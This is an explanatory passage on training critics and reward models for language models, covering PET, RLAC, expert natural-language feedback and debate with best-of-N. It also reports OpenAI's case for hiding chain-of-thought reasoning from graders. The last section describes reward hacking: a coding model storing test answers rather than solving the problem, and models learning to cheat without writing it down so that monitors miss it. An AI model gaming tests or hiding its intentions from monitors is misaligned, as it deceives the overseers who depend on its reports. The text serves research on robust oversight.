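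Researchers tested the method, called PET, on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with a billion parameters. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each generated summary with one written by a person. Without selection, the generator's summaries won 25.6 per cent of these comparisons.

| N | Win rate with ordinary reward model | Win rate with pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
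| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

(The paper's caption attributes these figures to a set of film reviews, but they match its summarisation results elsewhere.) The pessimistic reward model did better at every N. However, the ordinary model's win rate never fell as N grew, so it showed no over-optimisation in this range, and it trailed the pessimistic model most at N = 16, where selection was weakest. PET may therefore have made the critic better at ranking summaries in general. That would be useful, but it is different from removing errors that only heavy optimisation would expose.

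Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty was a harder test. Xu and colleagues trained generators with PPO against both reward models and measured how far each generator moved:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9.2) | 7.2% (KL 192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (KL 11.6) | 40.8% (KL 114.0) |

Removing the penalty ruined the generator trained against the ordinary reward model but improved the one trained against the pessimistic model. Yet the best result with the pessimistic model was only 0.6 points above the result with the ordinary model and the usual penalty. On this task, PET made the penalty unnecessary but didn't produce clearly better summaries. It did better on the film reviews, where the task was to continue a review positively and the true objective was available, scoring 98.3 per cent against 95.0 for DPO, the next best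 method.

All the summary results rely on a single LLM judge, which is a weak check on a generator that has changed so much, given how easily Liu and colleagues' generators misled theirs. PET also ends before the generator's training begins, and its winners all come from the starting generator, so the reward model is never trained on the outputs that reinforcement learning later produces.

### Checking only the likeliest fault

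*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, trains the critic and the generator together. The method is for tasks with many separate requirements, such as a biography in which every claim should be true or a program that should handle every possible input. Checking every requirement may be impractical or impossible, so the critic names one thing that is probably wrong with an output, and an external validator checks only that. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

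Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if output a, written for prompt s, meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. The objective is

max over generators, min over critics, of the average R(s, a, c),

where the critic chooses c after reading the output. A perfect critic would name a violated requirement whenever there was one. R would then be 1 only for outputs that met every requirement, so the average would equal the share of fully correct outputs. A real critic misses some faults, which makes the generator look better than it is.

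The generator writes several outputs per prompt, and the critic proposes several faults per output. The validator's verdicts sort the outputs into winners and losers, and DPO trains the generator on pairs of the two. DPO can also train the critic, with real faults as winners and false or invalid accusations as losers.

The researchers had Qwen3 models write short biographies, with FactScore, an automated checker that relies on Wikipedia, as the validator. They trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by the 8-billion-parameter model:

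| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC did about as well as checking every fact, with fewer than a fifth of the validator calls. That count excludes the computation needed to run and train the critic. FactScore supplied both the training verdicts and the final grades, so these figures would not show whether the generator had learned to exploit a flaw in FactScore.

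For programming, RLAC trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems. The model's average score over several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on all the available tests and 55.3 for training with a fixed reward model. RLAC ran 192,000 tests, while the method using all available tests ran about 7.86 million. But that method also trained on eleven times as many problems, so it ran less than four times as many tests per problem as RLAC.

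To test whether the critic had to keep learning, the researchers repeated the experiments with a frozen one. On biographies by the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts was slightly higher with the frozen critic, at 82.5 per cent against 81.7, because the generator wrote less. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept learning. On code, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent in three rounds, as the generator adapted to it. The learning critic's share stayed above 39 per cent. The final HumanEval scores differed by only two of the benchmark's 164 problems, at 92.1 per cent with the frozen critic and 93.3 with the learning one.

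The validator mattered more than either version of the critic. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the trained model got a smaller share of facts right than the untrained model. RLAC reduces the number of checks a developer has to run, but each check must still be reliable. It is hard to see what could serve as the validator for a short story.

### Fresh comments from an expert

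For stories, the reliable judge is usually a person with good taste and limited time. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to train a generator when an expert can judge any single output well but can't judge them all. Their basic loop has four steps:

1. An expert writes detailed comments on a sample of the generator's current outputs and scores them.
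2. The developer uses the comments to improve a cheaper automated critic.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the generator against that critic.
4. When the expert's scores for new outputs start to fall, training stops and the loop begins again with comments on the latest outputs.

The expert in the experiments was a strong language model standing in for a person. In the first setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories and Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, was the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, with the larger Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The automated critic and the generator were copies of the same model, so the critic was no more capable than the model it graded.

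Ye and Benton first trained each generator directly on the expert's scores, using around 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. They treated these gains as the maximum and measured what share each cheaper method recovered:

| Task | Critic | Share of gain recovered | Reduction in expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Original instructions | 8% | – |
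| Stories | Instructions rewritten from comments | up to 35% | 50-fold |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, less data | about 80% | up to 20-fold |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, more data | 100% | 3-fold |
| Research plans | Original instructions | 39% | – |
| Research plans | Instructions rewritten from comments | about 35% | 30-fold |
| Research plans | Fine-tuned | 100% | 10-fold |

Ye and Benton rewrote the critic's instructions by turning ten sets of expert comments into a scoring guide. Each time, they generated 10 to 20 guides, kept the three that agreed best with the expert, and averaged their scores. They trained for 50 steps at a time, then had the expert grade about 100 new outputs to see whether quality had dropped. Most of the expert's work therefore went into comparing guides and deciding when to stop, and very little went into the guides themselves. For research plans, the rewriting didn't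 help, because Haiku with its original instructions did at least as well. For stories, nearly all of the improvement came before the second guide. Once the generator had adapted to the critic, new instructions did little to correct the critic's judgement.

Fine-tuning the critic worked much better. It learned to reproduce the expert's comments and score from an initial set of thousands of examples, with new ones added every few hundred steps. The initial set had to be large because a small amount of fine-tuning made the critic agree with the expert less than it had before. Because the additions came at fixed intervals, the expert didn't have to keep checking for a decline.

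The comments seem to have been essential. Ye and Benton also trained a critic to predict only the expert's scores, using as many examples as in the largest story experiment. Each update brought it back into agreement with the expert on the current outputs, but within 200 more training steps the generator was over-optimising against it again. A critic trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. A comment can identify whether the problem was the dialogue or the ending, which you can't tell from a score of 62.

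The critic that learned only from scores also output its number without writing anything first, which is another possible explanation for the result. Liu and colleagues' judges that didn't reason in writing also failed under training, though they had learned from a good judge's ratings. A critic that wrote its own reasoning but learned only from scores would help to separate the two effects.

Another experiment supports updating the critic on new outputs. Ye and Benton used each critic from successive rounds of the story experiment to train a new generator from the beginning. The critics agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained generator's stories. After several hundred training steps, the later critics agreed with the expert better. The critics from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the first critic, which had learned only from the untrained generator's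 stories, did not. An accuracy test on ordinary outputs would have missed this difference, as it did with Liu and colleagues' judges.

The choice of outputs for the expert to comment on mattered less. Choosing those the critic graded most inconsistently, or those where its judgment differed most from the expert's, worked no better than choosing at random.

These results come from two tasks and only one or two runs per method. Opus is also more convenient than a human expert. It can grade 100,000 stories, and its repeated scores for the same story vary by only 4 or 5 points. Even the story experiment with the fewest expert samples used 3,000, which would take a person 750 hours at 15 minutes per story. More importantly, Opus's scores were the measure of success. If a generator learned to get high scores from Opus for bad writing, the results would show that as a gain.

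### Giving each answer an opponent

A developer can also change what the critic reads. In debate, one model proposes an answer, a second argues against it, and a judge scores the answer after reading both. Each answer gets its own counterargument, so the judge gets new information as the answers change, even if nobody retrains the judge.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N to study debate in 2026 because training models to debate would have been much more expensive. The group calls the second model a critic, but "opponent" is clearer because the model gives no score. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique. With rebuttals, that came to about 52,500 texts and cost roughly $500 per question. The judge, a weaker Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, estimated the probability that the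 answer was right.

The selection is nested:

1. For each answer, best-of-M selects the critiques that most reduce the judge's score.
2. The judge's expected score under that selection becomes the answer's value.
3. Best-of-N selects the answer with the highest value.
4. An exact check, such as running hidden tests, shows whether that answer is right.

The researchers ranked a single pool of texts and used the ranking to calculate the effect of different values of N and M, much as Hilton and Gao did for ordinary best-of-N.

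Suppose a right answer scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 after three critiques, and a wrong answer scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The wrong answer scores higher on average, 0.7 to 0.6. But if the opponent always uses its most damaging critique, the right answer scores higher, 0.5 to 0.3. Strengthening the opponent helps if wrong answers have weaknesses that only a few critiques expose.

Without an opponent, stronger selection lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, while the judge's scores rose. The same procedure at the same selection strength raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Adding an opponent's critiques removed the decline on LiveCodeBench and raised accuracy on formal proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Adding rebuttals further improved accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on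 the proofs, where they made the judge more favourable to the answers it selected.

Some of this could have come from the extra text alone, so the researchers gave the generator additional thinking equal in length to the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

Making the opponent stronger had almost no effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques gave about the same accuracy, on average, as not selecting critiques. The experiment was too noisy to detect a small benefit, because the main test had only 28 questions, ten of them from LiveCodeBench, and stronger selection left fewer texts to base the estimates on. A second test on 30 randomly chosen questions had broadly similar results.

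The unselected opponent was also a stronger comparison than it sounds, because each answer's value was the average of the judge's scores over all 50 critiques. A commenter who followed up on the study found that averaging over more critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the most damaging ones added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A developer who uses only one critique per answer would probably see a smaller gain than the study reports.

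On five of the ten programming problems, selecting stronger critiques did help. The researchers attribute this to critiques that found a numerical counterexample. In one problem, a marker moves at random between connected points, and the program must calculate the average number of moves it takes to visit them all. One proposed solution used a wrong formula, which gives 6 moves when the marker starts in the middle of three points in a row. A weak critique also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula worked for that case, and the judge gave the solution a 59 per cent chance of being right. A stronger critique calculated 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

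The correct answer is 5, because the marker needs one move to reach an end and four more, on average, to reach the other. The stronger critique gave the right verdict but the wrong number, and the judge accepted it. A judge that doesn't check arithmetic could also reject a correct solution because of an invented counterexample, and selecting the most damaging critiques would make such inventions more common. This might partly explain why stronger opponents helped so little, though one example can't establish it.

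The study trained no generator, so it can't show whether training through debate would spread one way of fooling the judge to every question.

### Hiding the generator's reasoning

Expert comments and critiques both work by giving the critic more to read, but OpenAI recommends withholding the generator's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders shouldn't be able to see this reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitoring of it. The recommendation is one of the early guidelines for reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most capable models in its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026.

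Developers use separate monitors to look for signs of cheating in this reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Suppose a coding model writes that the tests cover only three inputs, so it will store those three answers instead of solving the problem. A grader that reads this can give the attempt a low score. Training then makes the whole attempt less likely, but the model can recover the reward either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The second may be easier to learn, and it would remove the signs that the monitor looks for.

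Hiding the reasoning makes the grader less accurate. If the final program passes every test, a grader that can't see the reasoning may reward it in full. OpenAI's guidelines also call for graders that penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, so the graders have to detect these attempts from the model's actions and outputs. The monitor can still alert people to attempts the graders miss, as long as its verdict doesn't become part of the reward.

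OpenAI found that it had accidentally shown graders the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models, and it published an analysis of whether this had made the models harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the models had not become harder to monitor.
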